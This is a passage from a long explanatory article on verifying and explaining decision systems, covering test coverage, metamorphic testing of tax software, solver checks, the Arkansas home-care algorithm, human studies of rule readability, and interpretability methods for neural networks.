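Starting from Ben's case would reveal the mistake, because his grant should end when his income rises. Reversing Ana's inputs two at a time would also reveal it and takes only ten more runs. But 100 inputs have 4,950 pairs, and if an applicant were needy for three independent reasons, the test would have to change three inputs at once.

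### The aviation criterion

Aviation authorities require a more systematic choice of cases for testing the most safety-critical aircraft software, known as modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how to meet this requirement under DO-178B, the standard that developers then followed to get US approval. A condition is a single yes/no test, such as "is a pensioner", and a decision is the whole formula that combines the conditions. The tests must make every condition and every decision come out both true and false. They must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself, so each condition needs a case in which it is a contrastive explanation on its own.

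Six cases are enough for the housing-grant formula:

| Case | Grant | Condition whose effect it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | yes | |
| Ben living outside the city | no | residence |
| Ben with savings of 12,000 | no | savings |
| Ben with an income of 20,900 | no | low income |
| Ben without a dependant | no | dependant |
| Carl | yes | pension |

Each refused case differs from Ben's actual case in one input. Carl's case is the same as Ben's without a dependant, except for the pension. The fourth case reveals the forgotten need condition, because the faulty program would give Ben the grant at an income of 20,900.

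Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally needs at least n + 1 test cases for a decision with n inputs, whereas running every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in five aircraft systems, and two of those expressions had 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests per second, running all combinations of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports a survey in which many developers still considered the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

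Criteria that require fewer test cases miss more errors. One such criterion requires only that the decision and each condition be true at least once and false at least once. For "A or B", two cases are enough, one with both conditions true and one with both false. A program that computed "A and B" by mistake would pass both. MC/DC prevents this by requiring cases in which only one of the two conditions is true.

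But MC/DC can miss a misplaced bracket. Suppose the programmer writes "L and (D or P)" instead of "(L and D) or P". The faulty program gives the right answer in all six cases above, and the cases achieve MC/DC for its formula too, but it refuses every pensioner whose income isn't low. The tester would have caught the error with a case in which Ben has a pension and an income of 20,900, which shows the effect of the pension just as well as Carl's case does.

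Coverage also can't reveal a rule that nobody wrote. If the pension rule were missing from the program, five cases would fully cover the four remaining conditions. DO-178B therefore requires testers to derive their cases from the requirements, then use coverage to find code those cases don't test. Coverage analysis can also expose conditions that serve no purpose. In an earlier example, a programmer restricted the family rule to applicants who are not pensioners. No pair of cases can show that this restriction affects the grant, so an MC/DC analysis would flag it.

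### Testing without knowing the right answer

All these tests require someone to know who should get the grant. For a complicated tax return, finding the correct answer may take an expert, and a tester can't hire one for each of thousands of cases. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

Metamorphic testing gets around it by comparing outputs with one another. A metamorphic relation states how the outputs for two related inputs must compare. A program that computes sines, for example, must give the same result for x and x + 2π, whatever that result is. For the housing grant, a tester could use these relations:

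- A rise in savings never turns a refusal into a grant.
- Gaining a pension never ends a grant.
- A pensioner's income makes no difference.

The program with the misplaced bracket satisfies the first two relations but violates the third, because Carl would lose his grant if his income rose. The tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing whether Carl should get the grant. However, a program that refused everyone would satisfy all three relations.

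### Sixteen relations for US tax software

Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) used this method on OpenTaxSolver, an open-source program for US tax returns, in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*. Its 2020 version has 110 input fields and 6,017 lines of code for the federal return. They had no explicit specification of the correct results, and privacy rules make real returns hard to get as test data.

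They worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 relations about allowances for old age and blindness, three tax credits, and itemized deductions, which are expenses that taxpayers list individually instead of taking a standard amount. Under one relation, a blind taxpayer must do at least as well as an otherwise identical taxpayer who can see. Most relations compare two taxpayers, but two compare four.

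Their tool, TenForty, invents a taxpayer at random, changes the relevant fields and compares the results. When it finds a larger violation than before, it continues the search from there. The researchers ran it for 15 minutes on each relation and repeated this ten times. The table adds up the average number of test cases per run for all the relations:

| Tax year | Relations tested | Test cases | Relations violated |
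|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 | 497,000 | 0 |
| 2019 | 15 | 495,000 | 0 |
| 2020 | 16 | 456,000 | 7 |
| 2021 | 16 | 417,000 | 6 |

The violations ranged from a handful of cases to every case tested:

| Relation | Failures in 2020 | Failures in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Earned income credit, married people filing separately | 16,381 of 19,936 | 0 of 32,343 |
| Earned income credit, couples above the income limit | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
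| Education credit, married people filing separately | 15,744 of 19,596 | 15,886 of 16,989 |
| Education credit, couples above the income limit | 18,166 of 18,193 | 16,494 of 16,528 |
| A larger education credit never makes an eligible couple worse off | 33 of 18,096 | 33 of 16,492 |
| Medical expenses up to 7.5% of income make no difference | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |
| Itemizing more than the standard deduction never makes a couple worse off | 10 of 36,235 | 8 of 32,363 |

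The earned income credit is for workers on low and moderate incomes. In 2020, couples above the income limit were not entitled to it, so claiming it should not have changed their tax. The claim changed their tax in every test case, which means the program accepted it without properly checking their income.

The first row improved in 2021 because a change in the law allowed married people filing separately to qualify for the credit. Nobody had updated that part of the program, but its missing check no longer violated the relation. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) cites these failures to keep up with the law as a reason to automate updates.

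To find out when the program failed, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues trained decision trees on the passed and failed cases. One tree showed that the medical-expenses relation failed when a taxpayer itemized and had expenses above $13,487. They suspect some of the rarer failures, which included cases with returns close to zero, came from rounding.

A random search can't prove that a program has no mistakes. The rarest failure in 2020 took 46 seconds on average to find, so a shorter search could easily have missed it. By the tool's statistical standard, 90 passes in a row from one starting case are strong evidence that at least 95% of the related cases would pass, but up to 5% could still fail.

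### Comparing rates of change

Even an exhaustive search can miss a mistake if the relation is too weak. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that taxes all income at 12%. It charges $2,400 instead of $2,168 on an income of $20,000, but it still satisfies the relation that a higher income never means less tax.

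They therefore compare how fast the tax rises over different income ranges. Between 35,000 and 40,525 dollars, a single person's correct tax rises by 12% of the extra income. Above 40,525 dollars the rate is 22%, so between 35,000 and 48,000 dollars the tax rises by about 18% of the extra income on average. The test requires the second figure to be higher than the first, and the flat tax fails it.

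Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues use such relations to check tax programs written by language models. One mistake they observed was applying the highest rate to the whole income instead of only the part above the limit. A program with this mistake would pass the test just described. It would compute a tax of 10,560 dollars on an income of 48,000, so the average rise from 35,000 would be 49% of the added income, which is still above 12%. To catch the mistake, the relation would also have to limit the rise to 22%.

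In their system, one language model turns the law into structured data, others write and review the code, and another looks for violations. The hardest of their six tasks was the taxation of retirement payments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working alone with step-by-step prompts, wrote code that passed 15% of the checks in the worst of ten attempts. As part of a team of models, it reached 78%. That team apparently did not include the metamorphic tester, so the improvement seems to come from dividing up the work. The models date from 2024, so the pass rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

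### Proof with a satisfiability solver

A SAT solver can replace the search with a proof. To check that a pensioner's income makes no difference, a tester gives the solver two copies of the grant formula. Both use the same values for R, S, D and P, but each has its own income input, L₁ or L₂. The tester then asks for values that satisfy

P and grant(R, S, L₁, D, P) ≠ grant(R, S, L₂, D, P)

Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the relation holds for every possible applicant. Here P makes the applicant needy in both copies, so both formulas reduce to "R and not S" and their results can't differ. For the program with the misplaced bracket, the solver could return two versions of Carl's case, one with a low income and one with a high income.

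The same method can prove that a particular decision is stable. For Ana, the proof succeeds if the tester allows only one of her income, dependant and pension to change, but fails if the tester allows two to change. The result therefore depends on the tester choosing sensibly which changes to allow.

A solver can also search for an applicant whom two versions of a program treat differently. This would expose both the forgotten need condition and the misplaced bracket, as long as one version is correct.

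A SAT solver handles yes/no inputs and relations between two cases well. Tax software also has numbers, loops and rounding, which are harder to translate into logical conditions. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues also allow relations that mix "for every" with "there is". They point out that finding violations is then PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe to be harder than the satisfiability problem, so they chose a random search.

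### Checking ensembles of trees

Solvers can also check models that are too large for a person to read, such as random forests and boosted trees. A boosted model adds up the scores from many trees and compares the total with a cut-off. Suppose the city used three small trees and gave the grant if the total was above 0:

- Tree A gives 2 points for an income below 20,000, and otherwise −1.
- Tree B gives 1 point for an income below 20,500, and otherwise −2.
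- Tree C gives 1 point for savings of at most 10,000, and otherwise −3.

To check whether a change of up to 500 in income could make Ben lose the grant, a program describes the model to the solver as a set of constraints. Each test, such as "income below 20,000", becomes a yes/no variable. One constraint ensures that any income below 20,000 is also below 20,500. Others ensure that each tree uses exactly one leaf and that this leaf agrees with the tests. The last constraints keep the income between 19,400 and 20,400 and require a total of 0 or less.

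| Ben's income | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Total | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 20,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| 20,000 to 20,499 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 20,500 or above | −1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | no |

The solver proves that the decision is stable, because none of the incomes in the permitted range leads to a refusal. If the tester permits a change of 1,000, the solver finds a counterexample at 20,500. The smallest change that ends the grant is 600, although Tree A changes its score after a rise of only 100.

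For a single tree, a program can check whether a permitted change to the input reaches any leaf with a different output. The work grows in proportion to the tree's size. An ensemble is harder to check because its output depends on one leaf from every tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of these are contradictory, and solvers can exclude large groups of them at once, but the problem is NP-hard and the time can grow exponentially in the worst case.

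*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that exact checks are generally possible for tree models, though computationally demanding, but not for the most advanced neural networks. It adds that testing whether a change of a fixed size alters the output can be much easier than finding the smallest change that does.

These checks cover one case at a time. A global check would require that no two similar cases get different outputs. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out that a model always fails such a test if its decision depends on a threshold in a continuous input. The original housing-grant rules fail it because of their income limit. A more useful check measures how often small changes alter the output, for example by counting the applicants with incomes within 100 of the limit. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*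 (2026) continues this work.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

A system in Arkansas shows what can happen when a state adopts rules without such tests. The state's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled and frail elderly people at home. Nurses decided how many hours of help each person received until 2016, when the state began using a set of rules instead.

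*ARChoices*, a guide from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented people who lost hours, describes the system. A nurse asks more than 280 questions, and the rules use some of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours.

The rules take up 16 pages. The inputs that can move someone between groups include:

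- how much help the person needs with moving in bed, using the toilet, getting on and off it, and eating
- diagnoses such as cerebral palsy, diabetes and pneumonia
- treatments such as dialysis or a ventilator
- recent problems such as fever, weight loss or pressure sores

Each group has a fixed number of hours, so a small change in one answer could have a large effect. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a single point for a fever in the previous three days could greatly change someone's hours for the entire year.

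Lawsuits revealed mistakes in the software. The Markup (2020) reports that its supplier had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. At a federal trial in 2016, Brant Fries, who designed the rules, worked out which group Ethel Jacobs, one of the plaintiffs, belonged in and got a different result from the state's software.

Changing one input at a time could have exposed the program's failure to account for diabetes. If adding or removing the diagnosis never changed the group assigned to any patient in a large and varied set, the program probably didn't use it. MC/DC measured on the code alone would not have revealed the omission, because the code had no diabetes condition to test. But to judge whether the omission was an error, the tester would also have needed to know which rules the state intended to use. The supplier had installed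 a version without diabetes that New York also used, and Fries did not consider this an error.

Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer in the case, said that catching pneumonia could reduce someone's hours by moving them to a different group. Fries denied it. The requirement that a new illness never reduces someone's hours is a metamorphic relation, and a tester could have checked it on thousands of invented patients.

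Fries could explain how the rules sorted people, but according to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. The nurses did not know how it worked either. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports De Liban's finding during the case that the state had not projected the size of the cuts. It probably could have, by running the new rules on earlier answers to the long questionnaire, which nurses had been using since 2013.

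The state lost in court mainly over how it had informed people. The judgment in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) upheld Jacobs's claims about inadequate notice but rejected her claims that the state lacked ascertainable standards. In a separate case, a state judge ruled in May 2018 that the public notice about the new rules had not explained the nature and significance of the change. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, he barred the state from using the system for anyone until it had properly adopted the rules.

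The state could not go back to relying on the nurses' judgement. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in June 2018 that the federal agency overseeing Medicaid would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

Nebraska now faces a similar dispute over an assessment tool from interRAI, the research network behind the Arkansas rules. *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (KFF Health News, 2026) reports that nearly 900 people with developmental disabilities lost funding for their daily care after the state adopted the tool. In August 2026, the state announced that a consulting firm would review it (Dunker, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*, 2026).

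## Can people follow rule-based models, and up to what size?

The usual argument for rules is that people can read them, but researchers have seldom checked this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called rules written in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what must happen over time, interpretable to people. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

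The existing experiments test different abilities: applying rules people can see, judging whether rules are right, and using learned rules from memory. People do much better at the first task than at the other two.

### Applying rules that are in view

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens. The study used aliens to stop people from relying on what they already knew. Each question gave some facts about an alien, usually two to ten lines of rules, and a recommendation. Participants checked whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

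In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to 900 people and added two tasks. In one, participants worked out a suitable recommendation themselves. In the other, one fact changed, and they had to decide whether this affected the recommendation's suitability.

Both teams varied the number of lines, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same inputs recurred. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time taken to answer correctly, first for food and then for medicine.

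| Change to the rules | Added seconds, 2018 | Added seconds, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 and 3.3 | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 and 4.6 | 5.9 and 6.0 |
| Concepts written out in full instead of defined separately | −15.3 and −11.8 | −7.9 and −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the inputs | 2.4 and 2.1 | 0.9 and 1.9 |

The 2019 figures for repetition are small enough to be due to chance. Both teams had expected a separate definition, like that of "needy" in the housing-grant rules, to save time, but the third row shows that people were faster when the rule contained the full condition. A separate definition makes the reader find and combine two lines.

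Definitions may still be useful to rule writers. In the 2019 experiment, each defined concept appeared only twice, so defining it saved little repetition, whereas a benefits system might use "needy" in fifty rules. The aliens' concepts were also unfamiliar. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Schmid and others in which people were sometimes faster when they recognized the intermediate concepts.

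People took more time with longer rule sets, but their accuracy changed little, partly because the researchers told them to put accuracy first and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. Only 52 to 70 of the 150 recruits remained in each of the 2019 experiments. The results therefore describe people who had already shown they could do the task, and those people could manage ten lines. Neither team tested a rule set nearly as large as the 83 definitions and rules in the French family benefits program.

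People did worst when they had to decide whether a change in the facts would matter. This took them 9 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. In the two experiments on length, their odds of answering correctly were about a quarter and a fifth of those for working out a recommendation, even though a yes/no question is easier to guess. Lage and colleagues think that people worked out the original case and then the changed one, which gave them two chances to make a mistake. A reader who wants to know whether a pay rise would end Ana's grant also has to work out both cases, and must notice the pension rule in the second.

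The layout of the rules also affects how well people follow them. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju and others in which people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from an unordered rule set than from an ordered list. This is consistent with the problem of implicit context, since a reader of a list has to remember that none of the earlier rules applied. They also cite an experiment on credit decisions in which people were more accurate with tables than with the other formats.

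### Judging whether rules are right

Approving a rule set before it is used is harder than applying it. Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to check rule sets for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it avoids the red players, reaches a flag and brings it home. Participants saw a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed blue to lose. For example, rules that required blue to reach the flag but not to bring it home would allow blue to lose, even though some plans that obeyed them would win.

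On average, participants answered 13.6 of 30 questions correctly, or 45%. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognized valid rules, but they also approved most of the rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

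Notation doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some in English and some as decision trees. They preferred English, but the format made no significant difference to their scores. The 13 participants who knew formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to do somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

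The rule sets were short, with 17 to 49 symbols each, and within that range their length had no clear effect. The task was hard because participants had to consider every plan the rules allowed. They were also new to it and had only brief training. People who scored low might still have been able to check whether one particular plan obeyed the rules, which is closer to what the alien experiments tested.

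People also misread the individual words of temporal logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students in an applied logic course and researchers who had used the language before. The participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Group | Wrong when translating into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 (57) | 23% | 47% |
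| Researchers, 2021 (29) | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 (11) | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing temporal logic formulas was to leave out "always". Suppose a city wants to give a grant to anyone who becomes a pensioner. The formula "if a pensioner, then a grant" covers only the first moment, so someone who became a pensioner a year later would have no claim under it unless the writer put "always" in front.

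Many students misread "until" in temporal logic formulas. In everyday English, a city can pay a grant until the applicant finds work even if the applicant never does, but in temporal logic, "grant until work" is true only if the applicant eventually finds work. About half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 missed this requirement. Greenman and colleagues began their research after hearing a roboticist who was introducing the language make a mistake that nobody else in the audience seemed to notice.

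Siu and colleagues also describe older experiments in which Vinter and others tested computer scientists trained in Z, another formal language. When the rules mentioned real-world things, participants tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the logic. A reader who takes "needy" in its everyday sense makes the same kind of mistake.

The bias towards approval also appears with a more familiar notation. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people who knew the programming language Python to judge whether assertions that language models had written for short functions were correct. An assertion is a condition that must be true at some point in a program, in this case when a function returns its result.

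Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Programming experience did not predict accuracy.

The largest gap occurred with a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it returns [1]. The incorrect assertion keeps duplicates from the first list, so it passes only if the function returns [1, 1]. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% judged it correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the mistake.

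Explanations in English did not help overall, and even comments that matched the assertion exactly brought no significant improvement. Accuracy was 54% when a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions and 63% when there was no comment, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants were still more confident with the incomplete comments than with none.

In a second study, ten programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. They did well when they could compare the assertion with the function's description one condition at a time, because a missing condition then stood out. To confirm that an assertion was wrong, they often worked through an example that broke it. In the main experiment, people spent longer on the incorrect assertions they caught (123 seconds on average) than on those they accepted (97 seconds).

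GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. It is better evidence of how well people review assertions, but each function was short and had only one assertion, and reviewers of larger programs usually have more to check.

Looking at a few examples can also give false confidence. The housing-grant formula with the misplaced bracket gives the right decision in 30 of the 32 possible cases, including those of Ana, Ben and Carl.

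### Learning from rules

Reading rules can still teach people something they would not have worked out alone. In the 1980s, Donald Michie proposed "ultra-strong" as the most demanding standard for a learning program. A program meets it if people who study its rules do better at the task than people who study only the training examples.

Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and others reported the first success in 2018. They used inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that produces logic programs from examples. Participants could not work out a relation between objects from the examples alone, but they could apply it correctly after reading the learned definition. The researchers also found that meaningless names for intermediate concepts affected how well people understood a program. This supports the earlier observation that the housing-grant rules become harder to read if "needy"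 is called G2.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that learned rules can also make people worse at a task. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources so that participants could not rely on experience. A learning program produced rules for winning in one, two or three moves.

The rule for winning in two moves relies on pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The player makes a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of the two, so the player wins on the next turn. The rule for winning in three moves starts with a move that creates a single pair. The opponent has to block it, and the player must then be able to win in two moves. This rule has seven clauses when written out in full.

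The main analysis covered 58 people from Mechanical Turk with average initial scores. All practised on nine positions and saw the correct moves. Half also saw explanations based on the learned rules.

| Position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | no clear effect |
| Win in two moves | better than practice alone |
| Win in three moves | worse than practice alone |

Ai and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and saves work when people apply it. The rule for winning in one move saves no work, because a player can look for the winning square. The rule for winning in two moves lets a player count pairs instead of searching through the opponent's replies. The rule for three moves was apparently too long, and people who remembered only part of it played worse than people who worked out their own approach.

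The estimated limit is two clauses for the Mechanical Turk participants and four for a group of university students, based on how much of the three-move strategy people could write down afterwards. These figures are very rough. Only 30 people from Mechanical Turk and 13 students answered the written questions. The longest rule also required the most thinking ahead, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect.

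The limit of two to four clauses and the finding that people can handle ten lines are compatible because participants in the alien experiments had the rules in front of them, while the players had to remember them. A clerk who can look up the housing regulation can therefore manage a longer rule set than a doctor applying a guideline from memory.

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity. Some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones, and people who also saw machine-learned explanations adapted their strategies and performed better. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations written by a language model were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

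### Long rule lists and compact networks

Machine learning can easily produce rule sets far larger than any of these limits. Ai and colleagues mention early programs that learned decision trees for chess endgames. The trees were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them.

Lipton concluded from such cases that if transparency means a person can work through the whole model, a long rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Suppose an award requires any ten of twenty qualifications. A single unit of a network can compute this by adding 1 for each qualification and outputting "yes" if the total is at least 10. Anyone can do the same by counting. But if each rule can only list individual qualifications, the rule set needs 184,756 rules, one for every possible group of ten.

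The example shows that a model's type doesn't determine whether people can follow it. But the networks in common use still have far too many units for anyone to work through.

In 2019, Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an argument that can serve as a reply to Lipton. She wrote that people often don't have to choose between a huge rule list and an opaque network. A sparse model, with only a few rules or conditions, is often about as accurate as a complex one if the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age or income. She did not claim that a short list of rules about individual pixels could recognize a face.

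One of her examples is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use.

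The short rule list and the complex score are both wrong in about a third of cases, so their similar accuracy may partly reflect how hard it is to predict arrests from such data. But the score's complexity is hard to justify if it predicts no better. The short list also makes questionable choices easy to see, such as changing the prediction for a man with one earlier offence from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 21st birthday.

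Finding a good sparse model takes more computation than finding a large one. Ordinary programs build a tree greedily, choosing the test that looks best at each step and never revising it. Programs for optimal sparse trees compare whole trees instead and minimize

share of wrong decisions + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the price of an extra leaf. With λ = 0.02, a leaf is worth adding only if it prevents mistakes in at least 2% of cases.

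For the housing grant, the tree with six leaves makes no mistakes and has a penalty of 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. A tree that tests only residence, savings and pension has four leaves. If all 32 combinations are equally likely, it is wrong in one of them, Ben's, so its penalty is 1/32 + 4 × 0.02, or about 0.11. The program would therefore choose the smaller tree, which is 97% accurate but refuses everyone who qualifies only through the family rule. Among the more realistic applicants described earlier, who are all residents without large savings, 22.5% are in Ben's position, so with those data the program would keep the family rule.

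The number of possible trees grows so fast that searching for the best one used to be impractical for many datasets. In 2022, Hayden McTavish, Rudin and others sped up the search by several orders of magnitude, using an opaque model they had already trained to guide it. In many of their tests, the resulting small trees were as accurate as the opaque model. In 2025, Varun Babbar, Rudin and others found that searching thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves was also far faster, with almost no loss of accuracy.

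These results support Rudin's claim about accuracy on tables of data, but her group did not test whether people understood the trees. Izza and colleagues showed that even the best small trees can have paths with unnecessary conditions.

The number of leaves is also an incomplete measure of readability. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) asked 73 people to compare equally good ways of packing items into bins. People found a solution easier to understand if its display was sorted by size and if it resembled the result of a simple packing method. Packing plans are not rules, but two trees with the same number of leaves may also differ in how easy they are to understand.

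### When the rules lack the right concept

Some simple ideas need a large model because the language of the rules can't express them directly. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) gives the example of a boundary at y = x. A person can say in one sentence that the answer depends on which of two numbers is larger. An ordinary decision tree can only compare one input at a time with a fixed limit, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

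Suppose the city replaced its savings limit with a rule that excludes anyone whose savings exceed their income, and that both amounts range from 0 to 20,000. A tree could divide incomes into 25 bands of 800 and compare each applicant's savings with the middle of their income band. For incomes between 8,000 and 8,800, it would exclude anyone with savings above 8,400. The city's rule excludes an applicant with an income of 8,100 and savings of 8,300, but the tree does not.

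With n bands, the tree has 2n leaves. If all combinations of income and savings are equally likely, its share of wrong decisions is

1/(4n)

The tree with 25 bands has 50 leaves and is wrong in 1% of cases. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% takes 500 leaves, and no finite tree gets every case right.

Each decision is still easy to trace. With 25 bands, an applicant passes through at most six tests, and a clerk can check all of them against the file. But none of the tests compares savings with income. A reader who plotted the limits on a graph would see them rise along a diagonal, but would have to work out the rule from the graph because it isn't written anywhere in the tree. Sheh and Monteath therefore slightly overstate the problem when they consider such a collection of rules as uninformative to a person as the weights of a neural network.

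A single unit of a network can represent this boundary exactly, with a weight of 1 for savings and −1 for income. A tree can too, with one test and two leaves, if someone gives it "savings minus income" as an additional input. The rule for winning in two moves became short in the same way, because Ai and colleagues had given their program the concept of a pair.

Someone has to know which concept to add. A program can search for combinations itself if it is allowed to test weighted sums of the inputs, but it may choose a test such as "0.3 × income − 1.7 × savings is above 2,150". The tree stays small, but few readers could explain what that sum measures. Lage and colleagues cite a study that found people preferred trees without such tests.

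## How does explaining a neural network differ?

The unit that compares savings with income replaces a single rule. One artificial neuron of the same kind can compute the whole housing grant. It counts each input as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and gives the grant if

3R − 3S + L + D + 2P ≥ 5

| Applicant | Sum | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7 | yes |
| Ben | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | yes |
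| Carl | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | yes |
| Ben after his pay rise | 3 + 1 = 4 | no |

The neuron gives the same output as the rules on all 32 combinations. Anyone who lives elsewhere or has large savings gets a sum of at most 4. A resident without large savings starts at 3 and needs 2 more, which takes either a pension or both a low income and a dependant.

Sufficient reasons, contrastive explanations and sensitivity depend only on inputs and outputs, so they stay the same as well. The trace changes because it also depends on how the function is written. A program can log the neuron's five multiplications, their sum and the comparison with 5, but none of these steps corresponds to "needy".

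The weights, too, depend partly on how the rule is written. The neuron 11R − 11S + L + D + 10P ≥ 13 makes the same 32 decisions as the first neuron. A pension has twice the weight of a low income in the first neuron and ten times the weight in the second, although it affects each applicant's decision in the same way in both.

### Units without assigned meanings

This neuron is easy to read because its inputs have names. In a network with several layers, most units receive the outputs of other units, which have no assigned meaning. One unit might happen to output "yes" when L + D + 2P ≥ 2, which is exactly "needy". But a network could also compute S + P in one unit and S − P in another, and give the grant if

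3R + L + D − 0.5(S + P) − 2.5(S − P) ≥ 5

This is the original condition in another form, but neither unit represents a concept a housing officer would recognize. The first unit equals 1 both for a pensioner with small savings and for someone with large savings and no pension.

Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a further obstacle that would remain even if someone separated all the concepts. The network passes the concepts through a channel too narrow to keep them apart, so two concepts that never occur together can still have a strong connection. Such a connection looks like a rule but does nothing useful. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens (the word fragments it processes).

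### What each method assumes

Gradient attribution scores an input by how fast the network's result would rise or fall if that input changed slightly. For the housing neuron, the result is the sum before the comparison with 5, so each input's score is its weight, which is the same for every applicant. Carl's low income gets the same score as Ben's, although Carl's grant does not depend on it. In a network with several layers, the scores vary from case to case, but each still describes only the effect of a tiny change to one case.

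SHAP, one of the most popular attribution methods, uses only the model's outputs. It fixes the inputs to the applicant's values one after another, records how much each step changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. Marques-Silva argues that such scores lack rigour and can mislead people who rely on them. For example, if all combinations of inputs are equally likely, Carl's low income scores 0.017 and his lack of a dependant −0.041, although neither occurs in any of his sufficient reasons. His pension scores 0.25, so SHAP still ranks the inputs sensibly here.

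Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate mixed units. Each is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal values as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. In the example above, it should ideally turn S + P and S − P back into separate features for savings and pension. People or language models then label each feature from the inputs that activate it. The method assumes that the network's computation consists of such features, that the dictionary contains the important ones and that the labels are right.

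Circuit tracing goes further and looks for the connections between features. It replaces parts of the network with transcoders, a variant of the autoencoder that imitates what a part computes. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (2026), by a contributor to the forum LessWrong, replaces every part of GPT-2, an early language model, with transcoders and searches for the features that produce one particular behaviour. The result looks much like a derivation, with input features leading through intermediate ones to the output. But this derivation describes the replacement, so it explains the original network only to the extent that the two compute their outputs in the same way.

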